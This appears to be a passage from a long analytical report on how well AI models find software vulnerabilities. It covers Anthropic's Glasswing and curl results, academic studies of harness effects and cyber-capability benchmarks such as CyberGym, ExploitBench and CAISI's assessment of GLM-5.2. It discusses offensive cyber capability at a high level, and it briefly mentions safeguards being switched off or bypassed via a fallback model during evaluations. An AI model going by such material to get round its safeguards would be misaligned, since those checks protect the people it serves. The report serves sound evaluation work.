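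Duplicates also have little effect on the rate. Even if all 1,654 were among the confirmed findings, removing them from the numerator and denominator would lower the rate only to 92.2%. If all 419 withdrawn findings had also been confirmed and then proved false, the rate would be 83.4%. That is the worst case, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details.

The duplicates do support VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers, some of whom had received the same bug more than once.

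A more serious limitation is that "true positive" includes bugs that maintainers already knew about and "won't fix" bugs, which are real but may be outside what the project tries to defend against or in code that a program doesn't normally reach. Anthropic says the firms can make mistakes and calls the rate only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable but slow to rise.

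Claude's severity ratings were much less accurate by the maintainers' standards. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Echo saw a similar drop using automated tests instead of maintainers.

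### Why an unfixed finding may still be real

VulnCheck divides 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates to get a fix rate of 0.6%, which it calls "a staggering failure". But maintainers can fix only what they have heard about, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 of those, or 12.4%, as patched.

VulnCheck also says, based on the ledger, that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. But in September, Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's posts on Glasswing, noted that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, and by November it listed 208 more. The ledger may lag because it reveals a finding's details only when the disclosure period ends. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) also compared VulnCheck's post with the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism holds but part relies on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support. Cornelißen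 adds that neither source shows the flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own software.

A reported flaw can be real and still go unfixed. Maintainers hadn't yet responded to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports. For other reports, they may have accepted the finding but not finished the fix, or decided that the bug wasn't worth fixing. A fix also doesn't prove that a finding was a vulnerability, because maintainers fix ordinary bugs too.

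Human review is the main bottleneck. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It therefore introduced OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight to projects that sign up. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic says that no human has reviewed these reports and recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

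### 45 reports to curl

The projects that signed up included curl, a data-transfer tool and library with more than 20 billion installations. On 5 November 2026 it received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. By the time VulnCheck published its criticism four days later, curl's maintainers had made 34 of the reports public. They had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck cited this as another reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate.

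In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, because its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Anthropic's result therefore looks much better if ordinary bugs count, since 91% of the reports described a real problem but only 11% described a vulnerability. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs that curl accepted as real were still unfixed.

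The table shows how much the result depends on the judge and the question.

| Findings | Judge | Question | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's High and Critical issues | Automated proof of concept | Does it hold up at High severity? | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| Anthropic's reviewed findings | Firms engaged by Anthropic | Is the bug real? | 6,009 of 6,376 (94%) |
| curl, November | Maintainers | Is there a real problem? | 41 of 45 (91%) |
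| curl, November | Maintainers | Is it a vulnerability? | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The figures in the second and third rows measure nearly the same thing and are close to each other, so curl's results don't contradict the 94.2%. They suggest that "true positive" is a misleading name for that figure if readers take it to mean a confirmed vulnerability. The match could be partly luck, since Claude had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports as low severity, while the firms prioritize serious findings.

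A working demonstration doesn't prove that a problem is a vulnerability either. Anthropic's curl reports included test code that reproduced the problems, but most were still only bugs. In another post, Stenberg explains that AI models often combine options in odd sequences that no real application is likely to use. A problem that appears only in such a sequence puts hardly any users at risk, even though the demonstration works.

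Maintainers set their own standards for what counts as a vulnerability, and these can change. Each confirmed vulnerability means a CVE, an advisory and work for everyone who uses the software. Curl had been struggling with a flood of reports and had begun to raise its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Even so, Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

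### The flaws that Mythos missed in curl

Mythos had first scanned curl in May 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. The maintainers accepted one, at low severity. Three were false positives that described documented limits, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, but he noted that those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Mythos was therefore searching code from which others had removed many of the easier bugs.

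AISLE, one of those earlier tools, has since claimed two separate sets of six CVEs in curl. The first set came after the May scan, in a release with a record 18 CVEs. AISLE says that researchers using Anthropic's models found only one of the 18. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* describes the second set. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that "Mythos says it can’t find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE says it found the six within days.

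Curl's own posts support the claim that many flaws remained, though the figure of six in each set is AISLE's. In October, Stenberg announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, seven weeks after the two empty lists. Some of these may have been in newer code, but an empty list is still weak evidence that a program is safe.

These counts don't establish that AISLE searches better than Mythos. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort argues that CVE credits are independent evidence because the maintainers confirm each flaw. That confirmation shows the findings are real, but a count of credits leaves out the false alarms, the number of scans and the hours of human work behind them. Credit also goes to whoever reports a flaw first. Anthropic had confirmed many bugs that it hadn't yet reported, and Garrity counted 18 bugs that developers had fixed before Anthropic's report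 arrived. CVE credits therefore understate what Anthropic's models found. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the comparison and advertises curl as a user of its product.

Results from curl, which is heavily tested, may not carry over to other projects. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. Even in curl, Anthropic's later results were much stronger than its first. The May report listed no memory-safety flaws, but on 15 September, three weeks after Stenberg's post about the empty lists, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one in how curl handles uploads. A malicious server could have used it to run its own code on the user's computer, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. The curl project rated the flaw High, a severity it had given to only two other CVEs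 since 2021.

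## Academic experiments on scaffold, programming language and type of software

Curl is a heavily tested program written in C, so Anthropic's results there could reflect the model, the harness, the language or the kind of software. Vendors' tests rarely help separate these factors because they usually change several at once. Some academic studies come closer to changing only one. They isolate the effect of the harness, which many papers call a scaffold, fairly well, but that of the language much less well.

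### Seven models in five harnesses

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from four Chinese developers, each in one to four harnesses. Each task names a branch in a real C or C++ program (a point where the program can go one of two ways). The agent has to write an input that sends the program down the path it hasn't yet taken, but doesn't have to report flaws. For example, a font reader might run certain lines only if one table in the font file is empty and another is too long.

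Shi and colleagues made the tasks with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which code each one reaches. Whenever the fuzzer reached a new branch, they saved the branch as a task and kept the input secret. Every task has a solution, and running the program shows whether the agent has found one. The test needs no list of known flaws, no matching rule and no judge, so it avoids most of the scoring problems in the vendors' tests. But finding a flaw involves first suspecting it and then working out which input would trigger it, and the test covers only the second step, because the agents were told which branch to reach.

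The benchmark has 60 such tasks from 16 programs. In the easier version, the agent can check how close its latest input came to the branch. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in that version, with one attempt per task and default reasoning effort.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | – |
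| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% (Kimi Code) |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% (Qwen Coder), 1.7% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | – |

Five models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a generic harness. All five scored 14 to 32 points higher in Claude Code. Within Claude Code, the best and worst of the five were only 18 points apart, so for them the harness mattered more than the model. Adding Qwen3.8-Max widens the gap between models to 32 points, so the harness and the model then matter about equally.

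A developer's own harness isn't necessarily the best one for its model. Shi and colleagues also compared Terminus 2 with the harnesses that two developers make for their own models. Both developers' harnesses scored higher than Terminus 2, but Claude Code, which a competitor makes, more than doubled their scores.

The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 leading DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points in Claude Code and trailing it by 11 in Terminus 2. With about 60 tasks, the two models' 95% Wilson intervals overlap in both harnesses, so the reversal could be chance. The effect of the harness on GLM-5.2 is much too large to be chance, since the model's interval is 30% to 54% in Claude Code and roughly 5% to 20% in Terminus 2.

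Shi and colleagues excluded attempts without a valid score, so some of the Terminus 2 scores are based on fewer tasks than they seem to be. Kimi K2.6 solved one task and has a reported score of 3.7%, so only 27 of its attempts counted. Counting the excluded attempts as failures would widen the gap between harnesses. Despite its low score in Terminus 2, Kimi K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls per task there, compared with 68 in Kimi Code.

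Removing the distance check gives a cleaner experiment because the model, harness and tasks stay the same. In Claude Code, the average score fell from 36.4% to 19.3% without the check. Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored 35.0% with it. Without it, Kimi K3 solved 25.0% of the tasks and the other two solved 8.3% each, a threefold difference that testers would have missed if they had used only the easier version.

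Changing GLM-5.1's reasoning effort affected its score about as much as switching models would. In Claude Code, it solved 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. It ranked last of seven models at its default setting, but its high-effort score would have put it third. Benchmarks that run every model at its default setting therefore produce rankings that partly reflect those settings.

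To check whether the task has much to do with finding bugs, Shi and colleagues also let five models explore 11 programs for 12 hours each. The models found 13 distinct bugs, with some overlap between models. An early version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi K2.6 four, DeepSeek V4 Pro two and Qwen3.7-Max none. This is close to their order in the table, which is encouraging, but the counts are tiny and a bug isn't always a vulnerability.

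### Tuning a harness automatically

Claude Code and Terminus 2 are finished products that differ in many ways, so Shi and colleagues' results can't show which part of a harness helps. Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *MetaVul*, started with one simple harness and had an AI agent rewrite it repeatedly. The harness is a short Python program that presents a function to the model, tells it how to reason about the code and reads its verdict. The loop works like this:

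1. A detector (a model without tools or memory of earlier functions) uses the harness to judge 202 patched pairs of C and C++ functions.
2. The system scores the verdicts, mainly by the pair-correct score.
3. An optimizer (the same model in a separate session) reads all the earlier harnesses, their scores and the detector's answers alongside the correct ones. It then writes a new harness.
4. The loop repeats for up to 15 rounds, or stops early if several rounds bring no improvement.

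At the end, the system keeps every harness that no other harness beats on both the pair score and a second measure, which checks whether the model identified the correct type of flaw and at least one correct line. Ceka and colleagues then froze these harnesses and tested them on 430 pairs that the optimizer had not used, taken from PrimeVul, the dataset ZeroPath had used. The table shows the gains over the original harness in percentage points.

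| Model used for tuning | Tuning pairs | New pairs | New pairs, with a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 (Opus 5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 | 7.9 (GLM-4.7 Flash) |
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 | 8.4 (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 (GPT-OSS-120B) |

The paper's two headline gains, 23.3 points in tuning and 25.8 on new data, come from different models. Opus 4.6 kept only about a third of its gain on new pairs. If a vendor improved its harness on a benchmark and then published its score on that same benchmark, the score would reflect a tuning gain, like the 23.3 points, rather than a gain on new data.

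Tuning inflates scores in two ways. The optimizer has access to the correct answers, so it may write instructions that fit quirks of those 202 pairs. Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the score through luck, even if none of the changes had any effect. Testing on new data removes most of this inflation. But Ceka and colleagues report the best of DeepSeek's five final harnesses, and if they mean the best on the new pairs, the 25.8 also includes some luck.

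The gains for other models show that the optimizer didn't just adapt the harness to one model. Opus 5 gained more from Opus 4.6's harness than Opus 4.6 did, rising from about 21% to 36% of pairs. But all these tests have the same format, so they give no evidence that the harness would help a model search a repository.

The tuned harnesses mostly made the models more cautious, and the models flagged 31% to 49% fewer functions on the tuning pairs. Flagging fewer functions can by itself raise the score on a pair test, because a model that flags everything gets zero. The results for GPT-4o, an old model that Ceka and colleagues used to compare their method with earlier ones, are detailed enough to check whether this happened.

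| GPT-4o on 435 PrimeVul pairs | Original harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged (recall) | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| Fixed functions flagged | 53.8% | 33.1% |
| Difference between the two | 4.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Pairs correct | 17.0% | 23.7% |
| F1 | 54.7% | 48.6% |

The tuned harness more than doubled the difference in the third row, which would be zero for blind guessing, so it made GPT-4o better at telling the versions apart. The share of correct pairs is still below the 25% expected from coin tosses, and ranking the two harnesses by F1 would wrongly suggest that tuning had made GPT-4o worse.

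### Filtering a scanner's false alarms

*Sifting the Noise* has the most complete comparison of models and harnesses. It tests three models, each with three harnesses and with a plain prompt. The task is narrower than searching for flaws, since the model only decides whether to dismiss a scanner's alert. The main test used OWASP's synthetic Java suite, which includes 1,325 safe programs, 1,303 of which had been flagged by four scanners together. The table gives the share of safe programs still flagged after the model's review, so lower is better.

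| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks last with a plain prompt but first with SWE-agent. DeepSeek does best without an agent framework. It judged 145 programs correctly from a plain prompt but wrongly in SWE-agent, and the researchers found that all 145 were safe programs it had called vulnerable. With more freedom to explore in SWE-agent, it had often stopped checking the alert and started looking for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or cookies without a recommended setting.

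The scores in the table don't count real flaws that were wrongly dismissed, so a model that dismissed every alert would score a perfect 0%. The researchers measured wrong dismissals only for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, which dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. The other combinations might have dismissed fewer, so it is unclear whether the combination with the best score is the best filter.

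Which harness performed best also depended on the code being tested. On 50 alerts from real Java projects, Aider had the highest F1 with all three models. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%, barely above the plain prompt's 69.1%. The sample is too small to settle much, and one researcher labelled nearly all of it, but the result is a reason not to choose a harness based on results from a synthetic suite.

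A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to showing why a harness helps. The researchers ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 alerts from five recent C and C++ projects, removing one ability at a time from the agent.

| Setup | Alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 48 of 50 |
| Can't read configuration files | 49 |
| Can't run checks, such as calculations | 44 |
| Has to answer in one turn | 35 |
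| Can't open other files | 22 |
| Plain prompt | 34 |
| Plain prompt plus the files that the full agent had read | 35 |

Opening other files mattered most. Without it, the model usually said that it couldn't tell, rather than giving a wrong answer. Handing the model all the files that the successful agent had read (last row) improved its score by only one alert, so the benefit seems to come from following the evidence step by step and not just from having more code in view. The experiment would be worth repeating with a current model on several hundred alerts.

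### The same tools on C/C++ and Java

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on whole projects, using 265 known flaws of eight types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The tools included two general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6), five academic systems that build a model into a fixed analysis, and four rule-based scanners.

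The harness also made a large difference in this study. RepoAudit, one of the academic systems, uses a model to trace paths through the code and then applies its own rules to the output. With GPT-5.4, it found 2 of the 110 C/C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model. Giving the academic systems a newer model barely helped. IRIS uses a model to identify which functions matter to a conventional scanner. With GPT-4, it found 43 of the 105 Java flaws it supports. With GPT-5.4, it found 33, though it raised about half as many warnings.

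Semgrep's harness also restricts what the model reads, but it raised recall for every model in the company's July test, so the two sets of results conflict on whether specialised harnesses help. One difference is how much information about the code a system has in advance. RepoAudit recognises only the common functions for allocating and releasing memory, while large projects write their own. When Li and colleagues gave it a list of these functions for each project, it found 24 of the 50 memory leaks, up from none. The same list raised the number Codex found from 34 to 45.

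For the two coding agents, the recall on each type of flaw was as follows.

| Language | Type of flaw | Known flaws | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | Memory never released | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| C/C++ | Memory used after release | 25 | 40% | 36% |
| C/C++ | Null pointer used | 35 | 63% | 46% |
| C/C++ | All three types | 110 | 60% | 59% |
| Java | File or connection never closed | 50 | 78% | 90% |
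| Java | Path traversal | 49 | 76% | 90% |
| Java | Cross-site scripting | 28 | 50% | 64% |
| Java | Code injection | 17 | 41% | 88% |
| Java | Command injection | 11 | 18% | 45% |
| Java | All five types | 155 | 64% | 82% |

Claude Code's total recall is much higher for Java than for C/C++, while Codex's differs by only 4 points. These totals depend heavily on how many flaws of each type Li and colleagues included. Within Java alone, Codex's recall ranges from 18% to 78% depending on the type of flaw.

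Li and colleagues also measured false alarms by running the tools on current versions of 24 real projects or parts of projects. The table gives the number of warnings judged and the share judged false, which they call the false discovery rate (one minus precision).

| Tool | C/C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 9% of 22 | 32% of 22 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% of 54 | 82% of 77 |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 95% of 414 | – |
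| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | – | 79% of 268 |
| CodeQL | 86% of 729 | 77% of 100 |

The effect of programming language is no clearer here. Codex and Claude Code had lower false-alarm rates in C/C++ than in Java, but CodeQL's was lower in Java. Codex's two rates are based on only 2 and 7 false alarms, and their Wilson intervals overlap.

Codex judged all these warnings, including its own, which could have biased the results. The researchers checked a sample by hand, taking up to five accepted and five rejected warnings for each tool and project, and agreed with Codex on 94% of them. Codex never raised more than six warnings on a project, so the sample should have included all or nearly all of its own. Its low rate is therefore probably about right, but it doesn't measure how many flaws Codex missed in those projects.

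Li and colleagues then sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause, again with Codex's help. In 63%, the tool had treated a harmless piece of code as one that could receive an attacker's data or do damage with it. In another 15%, it hadn't followed the code across enough functions. For instance, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function returned without releasing memory, but the function that called it released that memory.

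The 63% share doesn't hold for every tool. IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly a third of the false alarms, most of them from that cause, and the share drops to 52% without it. The sorting rules also checked for that cause first and assigned each false alarm only one cause, so it took precedence when a false alarm had several. The share for Claude Code was 42%, and its other false alarms were spread fairly evenly over missing context, overlooked safety checks and paths that the program can't take.

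### Android, smart contracts and Python

*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre and the University of the Aegean, covers the widest range of software of these experiments. It uses four datasets of code for Android apps, blockchain contracts and internet-connected devices, and concludes that no model was consistently best. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) described the study as comparing 11 models on all four datasets.

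Only two models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, ran on all four datasets, so the finding about types of software rests on those two. It may well be true, but two models can swap ranks between datasets for many reasons. The other nine models ran on a single Android dataset, because running them on the larger ones would have taken too much time and money. That dataset comes from the team's earlier *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), which used just over 100 code samples.

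One of those reasons is that automatic scanners decided which code in the larger Android dataset was vulnerable, so a model scores well there by agreeing with the scanners, even where they are wrong. The models are also old. They include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the journal received the paper in August 2025 but didn't publish it until July 2026, so the paper offers little guidance on which model to use now.

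Pellew and Raza, of Kolega.Dev, ran 15 scanners, ten of them general-purpose models, on 26 repositories, all in Python, with 676 labelled flaws and the 120 traps described earlier. All 26 are deliberately vulnerable applications written for teaching or hacking competitions. A high score on them might not carry over to ordinary Python programs, let alone to programs in another language.

### Language or type of flaw?

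Programs in different languages tend to have different flaws. C programmers manage memory themselves, so memory errors are common, while Java and Python handle most of that automatically. Missing permission checks are more common in web applications, which people rarely write in C. A model that is good at finding one type of flaw can therefore seem better at analyzing the languages where that flaw is common.

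Suppose a model finds 80% of injection flaws and 30% of missing permission checks, whatever the language. A Python test contains 80 injection flaws and 20 missing checks, while a Go test contains 20 injection flaws and 80 missing checks. The model's recall is 70% on the Python test and 40% on the Go test, even though the language made no difference.

A model's error rate can vary widely between types of flaw. In *Sifting the Noise*, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent wrongly dismissed 1% of the SQL injections and 85% of the cases of weak hashing (using an outdated method to scramble data such as passwords). Both types of flaw came from the same test suite and were in the same programming language.

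Leaks allow the closest comparison between languages in these studies, because forgetting to release memory in C is much like forgetting to close a file in Java. In Li and colleagues' test, both coding agents' recall on leaks was 10 points higher in Java than in C/C++. With 50 flaws in each language, the gap could be due to chance. The projects also differed. The C/C++ leaks came from the three repositories with the most cases, and one that the agents missed was in a file of more than 17,000 lines. In both languages, the flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files.

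Knowledge of the project may explain the gap better than language does. When the agents had a list of each project's own memory functions, Codex's recall on the C/C++ leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, above their Java scores. They had no such list for Java, so the comparison between languages isn't fair. But because a list of function names was enough to close the gap, the difficulty probably wasn't with C itself.

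The evidence that the harness affects scores is much stronger than the evidence that the language does. Three of these studies changed the harness while keeping the model and code the same, and in some cases scores moved by tens of points. None of the language comparisons kept the type of flaw, the projects and the labelling the same. The harness results don't support a general ranking of harnesses, though, since SWE-agent helped Claude Sonnet 4 and hurt DeepSeek.

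A better test of language would start from one type of flaw that occurs in many languages, such as path traversal. Researchers would collect web applications in Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, match them on size, age and popularity, and have the same people label the flaws by the same rules. They would run each model several times in the same harness. Repeating this for three or four types of flaw would show whether a model's weakness depends on the language or the type of flaw. The test would need about 300 flaws per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference like the one for leaks.

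Rewriting the same program in several languages would match the projects exactly, but the translations might not look like code that people write. OWASP's synthetic suites are an easy starting point because they already exist for both Java and Python. Neither approach would work well for memory errors. Using memory after releasing it is a common mistake in C but nearly impossible in ordinary Java, so C programs with that flaw have almost no Java equivalents to compare with.

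## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: what the developer, a vendor and a government institute reported

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of memory errors in C and C++. The same day, Semgrep reported that the model had an F1 score of 23.8% for finding missing permission checks in web applications. A month earlier, government institutes in the United States and Britain had tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, on building exploits and attacking simulated networks. A policymaker asking whether open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones will find all these results together.

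### What Z.ai claimed

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with claims about its programming ability but no cyber scores. CAISI quotes Z.ai as calling it "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding benchmarks and placing its ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens.

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art on CyberGym for vulnerability discovery" on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the gains came from later training, and Z.ai says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, because it had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

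GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). Its lead over Fable 5 is ten or eleven of the 1,507 tasks in a single run, and its 95% Wilson interval (82.6% to 86.2%) includes both rivals' scores. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code with maximum reasoning effort and no time limit, but doesn't describe the harness used for the other models. It also labels Fable 5's results "w/ fallback", so Opus 4.8 may have done some of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Axios didn't mention the fallback when it reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5.

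Current models score similarly on CyberGym. All eight in Z.ai's table scored between 77.2% and 84.5%, and GLM-5.2 came last, only 0.9 points behind Opus 4.8. Scores vary much more on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, GLM-5.3 54.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% and Fable 5 78.0%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 cases with up to six hours for each, while those two US models solved 247 and 293. Z.ai's table can therefore be cited to show either that GLM-5.3 is on par with the US models or that it is well behind them.

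Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

### Why 84.5% and 24% can both be right

The standard task in *CyberGym* is to reproduce a flaw, not to discover one. The agent gets a description of the flaw (median length 24 words), which usually includes its type, cause and approximate location. One description names the function that reads a certain image format and specifies that one part of the file has to be shorter than five bytes. Building a valid image file with that defect is still hard, but the agent doesn't have to work out which function to suspect. It succeeds if its file crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

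The benchmark also has a version without the description. GPT-4.1, now a very old model, solved 3.5% of the tasks in that version and about 9.4% with the description. An agent gets no credit for triggering a different flaw, so the 3.5% understates what GPT-4.1 could find.

Newer models show a similar drop in *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from some of the same researchers. It tested agents on 920 known flaws in two ways. In one, the agent got an input that crashed the program, along with the crash log, and had to repair the code. In the other, it got only the code and build tools, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The table gives each agent's success rate.

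| Agent | Repaired the flaw when shown the crash | Found and repaired any flaw unaided | Found and repaired the listed flaw unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 per task | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 per task | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4, $10 per task | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 found and fixed something in two-thirds of the programs, but usually not the flaw in the answer key. Given the results in the table, it isn't surprising that a model could score about 84% on flaws that someone has pointed out and far less when it has to search for them. However, repairing a flaw is different from reproducing one, and the researchers didn't test a GLM model.

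GLM-5.3's low F1 in Semgrep's test also comes almost entirely from missed flaws. Its precision was 81.6% and its recall 13.9%, so even with no false alarms its F1 would have been only 24.4%. CyberGym has no equivalent of precision, because an agent can try many inputs and failed attempts don't lower its score.

The tests differ in other ways that favour the higher score. A CyberGym agent sees whether the program crashed and can try again, but a missing permission check in a web application doesn't cause a crash. Z.ai gave the model a separate session for every flaw, whereas Semgrep's models had to find all the flaws in a repository without knowing how many there were. Nobody has measured how much each difference affects the scores. GLM-5.3 can find flaws that nobody has described to it, as it did in Echo's study, but the 84.5% doesn't show how many it can find.

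### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It rated the model level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capabilities. The table gives the main scores as percentages, with standard errors. The first two tests measure cyber ability and the last two measure programming.

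| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran the models in a general-purpose agent from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and adapted the agent for ExploitBench to match that benchmark's harness. It allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and a million weighted tokens for each CTF-Archive puzzle. The weighting counts each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as a small fraction of one.

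CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To check the installation, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. It tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

The standard errors for ExploitBench look too small. They match the result of treating every step of every task, over three runs, as a separate trial (41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968). But the steps depend on each other, since a model that can't crash the program won't take control of it. If a model always passed or failed all the steps of a task together, GLM-5.2's standard error would be 6.4 points instead of 0.9. The right value is probably in between. The 36-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is large even compared with the higher value, but the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

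The comparison with Opus 4.6 comes from item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results gives one ability score per model, even if some models lack results for some tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve 10 in 11 if its score were 400 points higher.

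A single ability score per model implies that the higher-scoring model is better at every kind of task. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 4.9 on CTF-Archive. The smaller gap could be chance, but a single score can't show that a model's lead on one test disappears on another.

CAISI disputes part of Z.ai's claim about programming. It agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another language. CAISI made this test itself and keeps it private. It says it relies on the test because it is "uncontaminated", meaning the models can't have seen the tasks in training.

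The scores fit that concern, but they don't prove that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public test. GLM-5.2 scored 34 points lower on PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, compared with drops of 26 points for Opus 4.8 and 3 points for GPT-5.5. PortBench may be harder, or suit some models better. The cyber results lack that protection because ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public.

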